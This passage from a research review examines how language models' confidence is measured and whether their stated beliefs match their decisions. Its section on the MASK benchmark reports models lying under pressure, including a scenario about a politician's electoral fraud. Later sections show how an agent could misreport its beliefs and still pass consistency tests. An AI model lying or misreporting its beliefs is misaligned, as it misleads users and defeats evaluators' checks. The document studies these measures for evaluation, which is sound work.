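| Sampling frequency | Temperature; number of samples; identical or reworded questions; which wordings count as one answer; whether each sample includes reasoning |

### An early disagreement

In 2023, two papers reached opposite conclusions about whether asking a model for its confidence works better than sampling its answers. Tian and colleagues tested five models on factual questions and found that the probabilities the models stated were usually better calibrated than the frequencies of their answers across ten samples. They measured this with expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. For ChatGPT on science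 questions, the error was 0.256 with sampling and 0.234 with a stated probability. The error fell to 0.065 when the model listed four guesses with a probability for each.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models were badly overconfident when they stated their confidence as a number, mostly choosing multiples of 5 between 80 and 100%. Agreement among five sampled answers was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5 on school arithmetic, AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 0.548 with stated confidence to 0.927 with sampling.

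Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. A model can be well calibrated and still give no indication of which answers are wrong. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the arithmetic questions right and its stated confidence was 100% every time, so its calibration error was only 0.064. Tian and colleagues reported their main gains in calibration. On their measure of ranking, ChatGPT's sampled and stated probabilities scored almost the same on the science questions (0.752 and 0.744).

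The prompts differed too. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses, as Tian and colleagues had done, its average calibration error was 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 from sampling. Sampling still had the higher average AUROC, 0.730 against 0.652, but almost all of that lead came from arithmetic. Over the other four datasets, sampling averaged 0.681 and asking for several guesses averaged 0.669. Errors in arithmetic often differ from one attempt to the next, so disagreement between samples reveals them, while a model that has learned a false fact may give the same wrong answer every time.

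These differences seem to explain most of the conflict, although neither paper varied them one at a time. Tian and colleagues made their comparison with sampled frequencies, as Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Later writers have sometimes added to the confusion by saying that the comparison was with token probabilities.

### The same answers with different scores

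Kim and Kang tested how much the measurement procedure matters when the answers do not change. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, giving 20 combinations. For every question, they held fixed the model's answer, its stated probability and the judgement of whether the answer was correct. They measured the answer's length-normalised token score after different prompts.

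The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a short guess and a probability. The token scores also ranked the answers differently, and their average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the stated probability's stayed at 0.702. An evaluator would therefore conclude that stated probabilities identify correct answers better than token scores if they used the bare question, but worse if they used the original prompt.

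The better readout changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes that were clear despite statistical uncertainty. It also changed in 8 combinations when Kim and Kang judged the readouts by calibration error. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, and asking for a probability had little further effect on the ranking. Given only the question, a model may tend to write a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low score because of its style. Lettered options remove much of this ambiguity, and with them, which readout had the higher AUROC never changed. Kim and Kang recommend reading the token score in the same prompt where the evaluator intends to use it.

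Stated probabilities also depend on wording. Kim and Kang gave the models correct trivia answers in two accepted forms, and the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence on average. This is about twice the gap between correct answers and plausible wrong ones (0.056). When the correct answers were in the less standard form, the models gave them slightly less confidence than the wrong answers.

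### Sampling against stated confidence in 2026

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared readouts from five Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of factual or mathematical questions. They used 500 questions for each of the 30 pairings of model and question set. They preregistered the prediction that three ways of asking for confidence would agree, with rank correlations of at least 0.60.

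The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five phrases, or decided whether to answer or pass when a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two. The correlation was 0.126 between the numbers and the phrases, 0.247 between the phrases and the decisions, and −0.069 between the numbers and the decisions. One reason for the low correlations is that 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to compare.

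They also sampled ten answers to each question and measured how well agreement among the answers distinguished right ones from wrong ones. They used resolution, which is higher when accuracy differs more between groups of answers with different confidence. Agreement had a resolution of 0.064, compared with 0.032 for stated confidence, but sampling took roughly ten times as much computation. Agreement also had a higher calibration error, at 0.070 compared with 0.037.

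After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted the stated confidence to match past accuracy, it looked well calibrated mainly because it stayed close to the average. Only 28% of the answers in this comparison were right, so a readout that returned 0.28 for every question would have perfect calibration and a resolution of zero. The comparison covers only 842 questions from 10 of the 30 cells, because the other 20 lacked at least one usable signal.

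*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in stronger models. The study asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash the same 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.790 and 0.765 for agreement with three further samples.

DeepSeek's low score comes mostly from repeated errors. It gave nine wrong answers, and in four of those cases all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer. Even if every correct answer had also received full agreement, those four ties would have limited the AUROC to 5/9 + (4/9 × 1/2) ≈ 0.78. More samples would help only if some of them differed from those four wrong answers. With only nine errors, a couple of different answers could change the result considerably.

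Both studies judge a readout by whether it predicts correctness, so they penalise a readout that accurately reports a firmly held false belief. The high AUROC of stated confidence shows that the number contains information about likely errors, but not that the model was less sure when it chose the answer. The model may detect a likely error only when asked for a number.

Small changes in the question also altered the probabilities. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and either reworded the request for confidence or asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. The probabilities changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and crossed a threshold of 0.8 for 4 to 9% of answers.

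Asking a language model for more detail can make its answers less accurate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used problems with an exact reference posterior, such as the chance of a condition after a positive test. Asking for a weight alongside each of several estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. But within one set of weighted estimates, the errors of the weighted mean and the plain mean differed by only about 0.05 points. The request for weights had changed the estimates themselves, so an evaluator could not undo its effect by averaging them differently.

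### How the readout can reorder models

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measured token confidence and stated confidence on the same questions, using five prompt variants. On MMLU-Pro, their hardest test, which has ten options per question, the five main models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence.

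| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, token | Calibration error, stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |

Mistral is the second-best calibrated model and Phi the third by token confidence, but Phi is the best and Mistral the fourth by stated confidence. The gap between the two readouts was usually small on easier tests and sometimes reversed direction, so no single correction for overconfidence would fix the comparison.

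The values in the token column also depend on whether the probabilities of the valid answer letters are rescaled to sum to 1. Karmakar and Chatterjee rescaled them, and report that doing so changed the calibration error by an average of 0.149, more than the difference between Llama and Phi in the table.

### Replies without a usable number

Sometimes the evaluator's program can't find a number in the model's reply. In the study by Karmakar and Chatterjee, Mistral-7B usually gave usable confidence statements, but under one paraphrase of the prompt, only 0.2% of its replies on a sentiment test contained one. An average over all prompts would have hidden this failure.

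Dropping the unusable replies biases the result if they differ from the others. In Kim and Kang's study, the model with the highest rate of unusable replies (10.2%) often hit the length limit before it reached the probability, so the missing cases were disproportionately long answers. When Kim and Kang changed the scale to 0–100 and kept only replies with the expected label, they lost 74% of the replies from Llama-3-8B. Recent models may produce fewer unusable replies. In one stage of Jhang's study, 2,556 of 2,560 replies were usable on the first attempt.

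Programs that extract answers from models' replies can misread the answer as well as the confidence. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason before answering, accuracy on a science test seemed to fall from 71–90% to 10–20%. Their program had looked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or the start of its last line. Changing the program restored most of the lost accuracy.

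Evaluators handle unusable replies in different ways. Chattopadhayay and Halder recorded a uniform belief, which probably explains their odd result on the tiger problem. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) counts each one as a wrong answer given with maximum confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. In 80 replies it states 0.80, and 64 of these are right. The other 20 contain no usable number, and 6 of them are right. The calibration error is then:

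- 0 if the evaluator drops the 20 replies;
- 0.04 if the evaluator records a confidence of 0.5 for them;
- 0.20 if the evaluator counts them as wrong with a confidence of 1.

The last rule discourages a model from avoiding the question, but it also treats a formatting error as extreme overconfidence. Unless two models give usable replies at similar rates, comparing them partly measures how well each follows the format.

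### What counts as a lie

When evaluators use a readout to accuse a model of lying, the choice of readout has practical consequences. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it as true. The benchmark builds this intent into its scenarios and does not test for it separately. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a version of the benchmark that other evaluators can run, describes a scenario in which the model plays a politician's communications officer and has to answer a question about his electoral fraud.

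Ren and colleagues elicit the belief separately, with a neutral instruction to be a helpful assistant and no pressure to lie. They ask about the fact three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Another language model converts each reply into a definite answer, if it contains one. If the answers are inconsistent or amount to "I don't know", they record "no belief" and do not count the model's statement under pressure as a lie. They do not count evasive replies as lies either.

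This readout returns yes, no or nothing, so a probability has to pass through a consistency rule. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 85% of belief questions about a set of 100 facts, and each reply is independent. The table gives the expected number of lies under four rules:

| Rule for assigning a belief | If it always says "no" under pressure | If it always says "yes" under pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
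| One reply | 85 | 15 |
| Majority of three | 94 | 6 |
| All three agree | 61 | 0.3 |
| All five agree | 44 | Less than 0.01 |

The strict rules miss many probable lies in the middle column, but they almost never count a lie in the last column, where the model gives the answer it favours. The one-reply rule would make that model look dishonest 15 times. An evaluator who instead used a stated probability of 0.85 would count 100 lies in the middle column with a belief threshold of 0.8, and none with a threshold of 0.9.

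The published results also change with the way evaluators count statements. Ren and colleagues report how often each model lied in a single attempt, and how often it lied at least once in ten. The last column below divides their single-attempt lies by the total of lies and honest answers, leaving out evasions and missing beliefs:

| Model | One attempt | At least once in ten | Share of clear answers that were lies |
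| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 35.8% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 44.9% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% | 44.7% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% | 67% |

The smallest model lied least often in one attempt, but it gave few clear answers, and among those it lied more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This affects one of the benchmark's best-known findings, that models trained with more computing power are less honest (a rank correlation of −0.599). The relationship weakened when Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no belief, and disappeared when they also required honesty in all ten attempts.

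Other differences between the two sets of prompts may matter. In the fraud example, the model is encouraged to reason before it answers the belief question, but must answer the question under pressure with only "yes" or "no". Some of the contradictions could therefore come from the lack of reasoning. In another group of scenarios, Ren and colleagues do not elicit a belief. They state the facts in the prompt and assume that the model accepts them.

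Users of Inspect Evals can also adjust the consistency check by changing the number of belief questions and the tolerance for numerical answers. The maintainers relaxed the numerical check in November 2025. Their documentation reports an accuracy of 43.5% for GPT-4o on 300 examples, compared with 78.6% in the original paper. The two evaluations used different samples, but a strict check could also have lowered the score by leaving more examples without a belief.

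There is still a good case for the design. Comparing a model's statement with its own belief, rather than with the facts, avoids treating ignorance as dishonesty. The method needs only text, so evaluators can apply it to any language model. The scenarios also avoid claims of new evidence that might change the model's belief. The cases the method misses mostly make its count of dishonest answers too low. For example, a model that misleads someone by leaving out a fact is counted as evasive rather than dishonest, according to the announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*.

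Ren and colleagues checked the results in two other ways. Human labels for 150 examples led to the same final classification as the automated process 86.4% of the time. In a follow-up designed to remove the pressure, they then asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statements had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases the benchmark had classified as honest or lying. This is useful support, although these replies are also verbal reports, and the model may still have been in the role that led it to lie.

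## Testing reported beliefs against decisions

A language model will give a probability for almost anything, but the number may be unrelated to what the model does. An evaluator can check this by asking for a probability and a decision about the same case and testing whether the two are consistent. Decisions also depend on preferences, which Okcu and colleagues had to infer in their maze study. Yamin and colleagues devised two tests that don't require inferring preferences, because an agent that acts on its reported beliefs should pass them whatever its preferences are.

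### Two tests for any preferences

The evaluator needs cases whose true state θ they know but the model does not. For each case, the model sees the evidence x in one conversation and states a probability for θ. In a separate conversation it sees the same evidence and chooses an action. Yamin and colleagues then ask whether a near-rational agent that really held the stated probabilities could have produced these actions. Such an agent sets the probabilities of its actions, q, to maximise

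expected utility − C(q)

The cost C allows for randomness and habit. Depending on the choice of C, the agent might pick actions by a softmax over their expected utilities, or depart from a default policy only when it has enough to gain. The agent's utility can depend in any way on the action and the true state, but not directly on the evidence. Without that restriction, an evaluator could explain any behaviour as a preference for certain actions after certain evidence, without attributing any beliefs to the agent.

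Belief sufficiency means that once we know an agent's belief, we learn nothing more about the true state from its action. This holds because evidence affects the agent's choice only through its belief, so cases with the same belief have the same action probabilities, and any remaining variation is chance. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem reports a 0.85 probability that the tiger is on the left after one sound from the left and also after two, but opens the right door only after two. When it reports 0.85, the tiger is on the left 85% of the time if the agent listens and 97% of the time if it opens the door. We can therefore learn more about the tiger's location from the action than from the report alone, so the agent cannot have been acting on a belief of 0.85 in both cases.

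A report can be sufficient even when the belief it expresses is inaccurate. The agent that treats the sounds as only 70% accurate reports 0.845 after two sounds and always listens, so its action adds no information beyond its report.

An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random would also pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues add a monotonicity test, which checks that actions shift with reports in a consistent direction. With two possible states, each action has a number d, its utility in state 1 minus its utility in state 0. If state 1 is "the tiger is on the left", d is 110 for opening the right door, 0 for listening and −110 for opening the left door. As the agent's reported belief in state 1 rises, the average d of its choices must not fall.

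To see why, suppose the agent chooses a mixture of actions with average D at belief p, and another mixture with average D′ at a higher belief p′. Each mixture was the agent's best choice at its own belief, so swapping the two could not raise the agent's total payoff. The costs are the same before and after the swap, so they cancel, which leaves

(p′ − p)(D′ − D) ≥ 0

Since p′ is higher than p, D′ cannot be lower than D.

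The evaluator does not know d, but can search for values that fit. Yamin and colleagues sort the reports into five groups, from lowest to highest, and look for values of d that make the average rise from each group to the next. They scale d to run from 0 to 1, choose the values that make the smallest rise as large as possible, and record that rise. If the average still falls between any two consecutive groups, no preferences of this kind can explain the actions.

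### What passing leaves open

Yamin and colleagues prove that nothing else is testable with this kind of data. If a model passes both tests, some near-rational agent that truly holds the reported beliefs would produce the same combinations of reports, actions and true states. (The proof allows a slightly wider range of costs C.) To show that such a model's reports are false, an evaluator would have to assume something about its preferences, compare several tasks or look inside the model.

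An agent could therefore misreport its beliefs and still pass both tests. Suppose an agent correctly believes 0.85 after one sound and 0.970 after two, but reports 0.70 and 0.80. It listens after one sound and opens a door after two. It passes because each report corresponds to exactly one belief and the reports keep the beliefs in order. An honest agent with beliefs of 0.70 and 0.80 would behave identically if it counted the tiger's penalty as 40 instead of 100, because its threshold for opening a door would be 0.78. Checking the reports against the tiger's actual location would not distinguish the two agents either, because the honest agent's beliefs would be as badly calibrated as the false reports.

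### Results on medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnosis tasks. Two used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that a paediatrics expert had built for children with a fever and for children brought in for crying. They gave each language model 200 cases per task and presented each case five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

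A statistical test rejected sufficiency in all 16 pairings of model and task, and recalibrating the reports did not change this. To measure the size of the violations, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the report alone and then from the report and the action together. The table shows how much the action reduced the squared error:

| Model | Average reduction | Range over the four tasks | Tasks with clear strict monotonicity |
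| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Thinking, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.9 to 9.9% | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −3.5 to 22.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −0.1 to 18.4% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 5.0 to 30.1% | 2 |

The reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 pairings, so the violations were often small, especially for the stronger models. The exception was heart disease, where the reduction ranged from 9.9 to 22.4% across all four models.

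The data clearly supported strict monotonicity in 9 of the 16 pairings. In another six, they were compatible with choices that stayed the same between some groups of reports. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated monotonicity. No model clearly showed strict monotonicity on the diabetes task, where the actions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning added almost no information beyond its reports, possibly because it made the same decision for nearly every patient. An agent that always takes the same action passes the sufficiency test even if its reports are misleading, so a small violation of sufficiency is reassuring only if the agent's decisions vary.

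A model can fail the sufficiency test without withholding information. Suppose an agent hears one sound from the left in half the cases and two in the other half. When there are two, it has a 20% chance in each conversation of overlooking the second. It reports its belief honestly and opens a door only if that belief is 0.970. Because the report and the action come from separate conversations, the agent sometimes reports 0.85 in one and opens the door in the other. Among the cases where it reports 0.85, the tiger is on the left 97% of the time when the agent opens the door and about 85.5% of the time when it listens. The agent therefore fails the test, even though in every conversation it acts on the belief it would have reported there. Rounding has a similar effect, since a model that believes one patient's risk is 8% and another's is 12% may report 10% for both but treat them differently.

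Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the reports depended on the purpose of the question, which real beliefs should not do under Savage's theory. They told the models they would be scored by squared error, a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. The reports from GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question, but Llama's changed much more.

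### Coherence with the rules of probability

A model's reports can predict its actions and still break the rules of probability. Yamin and colleagues tested this by withholding one fact about a patient, such as age. The model's probability of disease should then equal the average of the probabilities it gives for each possible value of that fact, weighted by how likely it rates each value. Suppose a model puts the risk of disease at 20%, but also gives the patient a 60% chance of being over 50, with a risk of 30% if so and 10% if not. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 22%, which is inconsistent with its original answer by 2 percentage points.

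The language models were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. Models that did best on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on consistency.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, show one way in which the two properties can separate. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. Two of these are

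P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The answers deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's answers. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms were close to zero, and the error grew with each extra plus term. Larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern by supposing that a judge has coherent beliefs but pulls every answer towards 0.5. In their model, the judge draws N samples from its belief b and combines them with a prior of strength β, so its average answer is (Nb + β)/(N + 2β). If N is 8 and β is 1, this is 0.8b + 0.1. The first sum above then still averages zero, and the second averages 0.1. A rival account, in which random noise distorts the samples, fits the answers about as well.

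Pulling every report towards 0.5 in this way does not change the order of the reports or make any two of them equal. A model that did only this could pass both decision tests while failing many coherence tests. Conversely, a model could apply Bayes' rule perfectly when asked for a probability but ignore the result when it acts. The choice of coherence rule also matters, because a model that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies the first sum exactly.

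Coherence does not guarantee better answers, either. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a language model to update its beliefs and measured how far each deviated from Bayes' rule. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often performed better on the task, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' explicit probabilities describe the world badly. For example, a model might report that the sounds in the tiger problem are 70% accurate but estimate directly that two matching sounds make "left" 95% likely. Applying Bayes' rule to the 70% figure gives 84.5%, while the correct answer is 97.0%. Making the model coherent by trusting its 70% figure would therefore make its answer worse.

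Coherence also depends on whether the model can see its earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that beliefs elicited in different conversations frequently broke basic rules of probability, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue. The models may simply have adjusted later answers to fit earlier ones. Incoherence can still be a useful warning when the evaluator does not know the correct answer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) compared seven frontier models and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold and that persistent incoherence on a question was a sign of error.

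### Sixteen measurements of one belief

An evaluator who does not trust a single report can combine many answers. To infer one underlying belief z from them, Smolin and Wilder fit the following equations separately for each model and type of task:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

logit P(decision j is "yes") = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(z) is the log-odds of z. In the first equation, stated probabilities scatter around z, more tightly if φ is large. In the second, a "yes" becomes more likely as z rises, and βⱼ determines how abruptly. The model's decision threshold is the value of z at which logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, where it is equally likely to say yes or no. An agent in the tiger problem with a threshold of 0.90 and a β of 2 would open the right door 28% of the time at a belief of 0.85 and 93% of the time at 0.970.

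Smolin and Wilder collected 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, a model decides whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players have secret roles, and judges whether one of them is a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it predicts which of two conditions in a survey experiment produced the higher average outcome.

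Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, on a five-point verbal scale, or as a choice among ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented the decision in three ways, each with four different thresholds. For example, the model might have to screen anyone with at least a 10% chance of disease, consider a bet that wins 9 points or loses 1, or treat a missed case as 9 times as bad as a false alarm. All three call for the same decision if the model uses the numbers as stated.

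The researchers inferred z for new cases from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, z explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the held-back answers. It still explained roughly 60 to 80% in framings and domains that the researchers had left out when fitting the equations. Less capable models were much less predictable, particularly in new settings. Adding a second underlying number or allowing more flexible curves made almost no difference, so a single degree of belief seems to be enough for these tasks.

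For the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. An evaluator may therefore need to ask a strong model only one question, but relying on a single answer from a weak model loses much more predictive performance.

Weaker models often applied different thresholds to equivalent decisions. Many of them needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to take the same action under another framing. A model might report a 60% chance of an event and still decline a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, which is worth taking whenever the chance is above 33.3%. The model may still rank the cases consistently but convert its ranking into decisions differently under each framing. These framing effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted. Its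 thresholds were also the closest to the instructed ones.

Those thresholds matter because the scale of z comes from the model's reports. The first equation defines z as the average probability the model would state, so a model that consistently stated 0.70 when it acted on 0.85 would get a z of 0.70, and only misplaced thresholds would reveal the distortion. The stated probabilities are therefore probably on the right scale for a model whose thresholds match its instructions, but for the weaker models z is better read as a ranking of cases than as a probability.

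The design may also make models look more coherent than they would be elsewhere. Every prompt asked the model to reason first, and most of the decision prompts specified a probability, a payoff or a cost. This encourages a model to calculate a probability and compare it with a threshold, which it might not do otherwise. The researchers also dropped any case in which a program could not read all 16 answers. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra but only 63.0% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If the unreadable answers came from cases that confused the model, the weaker models' results are too favourable.

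### The model and the conversation

Smolin and Wilder traced about half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a case to the reasoning it had already written. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probabilities from each piece.

The reasoning also affected decisions. Answers in one conversation predicted other answers in the same conversation better than they predicted answers in another conversation about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin. But predictions across conversations were usually still better than chance, as one would expect if the model's training determines part of the belief and the reasoning determines the rest.

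Yamin and colleagues take the report and the action from separate conversations in their sufficiency test, so some of the violations they found may come from differences between conversations, as in the example of the overlooked sound. Smolin and Wilder found that, once they knew z, decisions added little information about the true state, with average violations below 5% for highly capable models. But they inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, which makes the test easier to pass.

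### Models that act against their stated confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, reached a much less favourable conclusion after testing seven models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their main experiment, the models gave probabilities for questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then could bet up to $100 at the market's odds. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 20%, the model should bet on the event, staking the full $100 to maximise expected money or $50 to maximise the expected logarithm of its money.

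Models bet on the side their stated beliefs favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. A model's choice of side was about 90% correlated between the two goals, so the bets were not random. The models seemed to follow something consistent that their reported beliefs did not capture.

The market's odds appeared only in the betting prompt, so the models had more information when they bet. This alone should not reverse a bet. If a model moved from 60% to 25% after seeing a market price of 20%, the event would still be underpriced by its own estimate. However, a model that fully adopted the market's probability would have no reason to prefer either side, and a small error could decide the bet.

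Some models may also have bet on the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one. If a model gives an event a 30% chance and the market price implies 20%, the event is the better bet even though it will probably not happen. Pal and colleagues first tested the models' betting skills on a fair coin with unfair odds, and most models did well. But both sides of a fair coin are equally likely, so the test could not reveal this mistake.

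The other two experiments required no calculation of odds. In one, the models could use a search tool if they were unsure of an answer to a trivia question. In the other, a user told them that their answer was wrong. A consistent model should search more often, and give in more often, when its confidence is low. Most models did so moderately, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence and behavior were almost unrelated. Mistral's stated confidence, for example, had almost no relationship to how often it searched.

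Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments, though this is a rough estimate because it is based on seven models. Pal and colleagues also compared readouts. Average consistency was 0.614 for sampling frequencies and 0.361 for stated probabilities, although the two were about equally well calibrated. However, they used sampling only in the user-challenge experiment and stated probabilities only in the other two, so this does not show that sampling is the better readout.

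Newer models can have a similar problem. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models answer or abstain on difficult questions. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, so answering raised the expected score only if the chance of being right was above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 10, this threshold is about 91%. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On one hard test, answering only when GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was above the threshold would have raised its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.537 to −0.087. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model did not act on.

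Wang and colleagues assume that the models adopt the payoffs in the prompt. A model that strongly prefers to answer might do so at any level of confidence, and its stated beliefs could still be sincere. Yamin and colleagues' tests would not flag such a model, because they allow any preferences.

### Causal evidence that confidence matters

Confidence and action could be correlated because both depend on something else, such as how hard a question looks. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to rule this out. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, and its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain. Confidence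 had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, the availability of relevant information online or the wording of the question.

To test causation, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 questions where that preference was weak. Without any change, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Adding the difference to its activations at the strongest setting reduced the abstention rate to 7.0%, and subtracting the difference raised the rate to 66.5%.

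Changing these activations clearly affects whether Gemma abstains, but the activations may not represent a belief about being right. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two sets of questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining. The difference in activations between the sets could therefore partly encode a general tendency to answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measure confidence by the same comparison. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so this measure almost determines whether it abstains.

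Their experiment with explicit thresholds gives better evidence that models can use confidence flexibly. When the prompt told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, it abstained more often as the threshold rose. But it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, but under 13 of 20 paraphrases Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. The researchers used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate.

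They also asked each model, separately, how likely its answer was to be correct. This stated confidence was worse than token probability at identifying correct answers. But each measure helped predict abstention even when the other was known, so an evaluator who used only one would miss part of what the model acts on.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from testing different models. Smolin and Wilder found strong coherence mainly in highly capable models, while Pal and colleagues tested older and often much smaller ones. But capability doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini were among the models that ignored penalties in the study by Wang and colleagues.

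The studies also define consistency differently. Smolin and Wilder fit a separate threshold to each prompt in their main analysis, so a model can do well by ranking cases consistently. Wang and colleagues require the model to apply the exact threshold that the payoffs imply. A model that acted whenever its belief exceeded 50%, whatever the stakes, would look coherent by the first standard and badly inconsistent by the second. Pal and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the models did worse when they had to place the correct bet than when they only had to search or give in more often at low confidence.

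The decisions also differ between studies. In Smolin and Wilder's three domains, the model judges a patient, a player or an experiment, and every prompt about a case contains the same evidence. Pal and colleagues add a market price or a user's objection between the belief and the action, and either could change the belief. In the abstention studies, the model decides whether to withhold its answer, which may conflict with a trained habit of answering. Prompts can weaken that habit. Most of the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested abstained often after being warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

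## Putting different agents on one scale

A readout that predicts one agent's decisions may still not be comparable with a readout from another agent. Suppose an evaluator gets 0.85 from a recurrent network and 0.97 from a language model. These numbers show that the language model is more confident only if both are for the same question and the same evidence, and if a belief of a given strength would produce the same number in both agents.

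### What has to match

The agents need to answer questions about the same events, because some events are harder to predict than others. An agent that always reports the base rate has an average squared error of 0.25 on events that happen half the time, and about 0.01 on events that happen 1% of the time. The mix of questions can also affect which agent looks better. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran simulated worlds up to a certain point, gave 24 language models a written report on each world, and asked for the probabilities of later events. They then replayed each world about 1,000 times to see how often each event happened. In a strategy game, the nine models that beat a simple base rate on rare events were the ones that gave the lowest probabilities overall, which made them less accurate on the more likely events.

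The agents also need the same evidence, which is hard to ensure when one of them can search the web. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a Nobel laureate that was restricted to pages from before the announcement but still returned a page that mentioned the prize. The question can also give away the answer. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, as if the year were 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the evaluator can already know the answer only if she has died. An agent that knows it is being tested in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer must be no.

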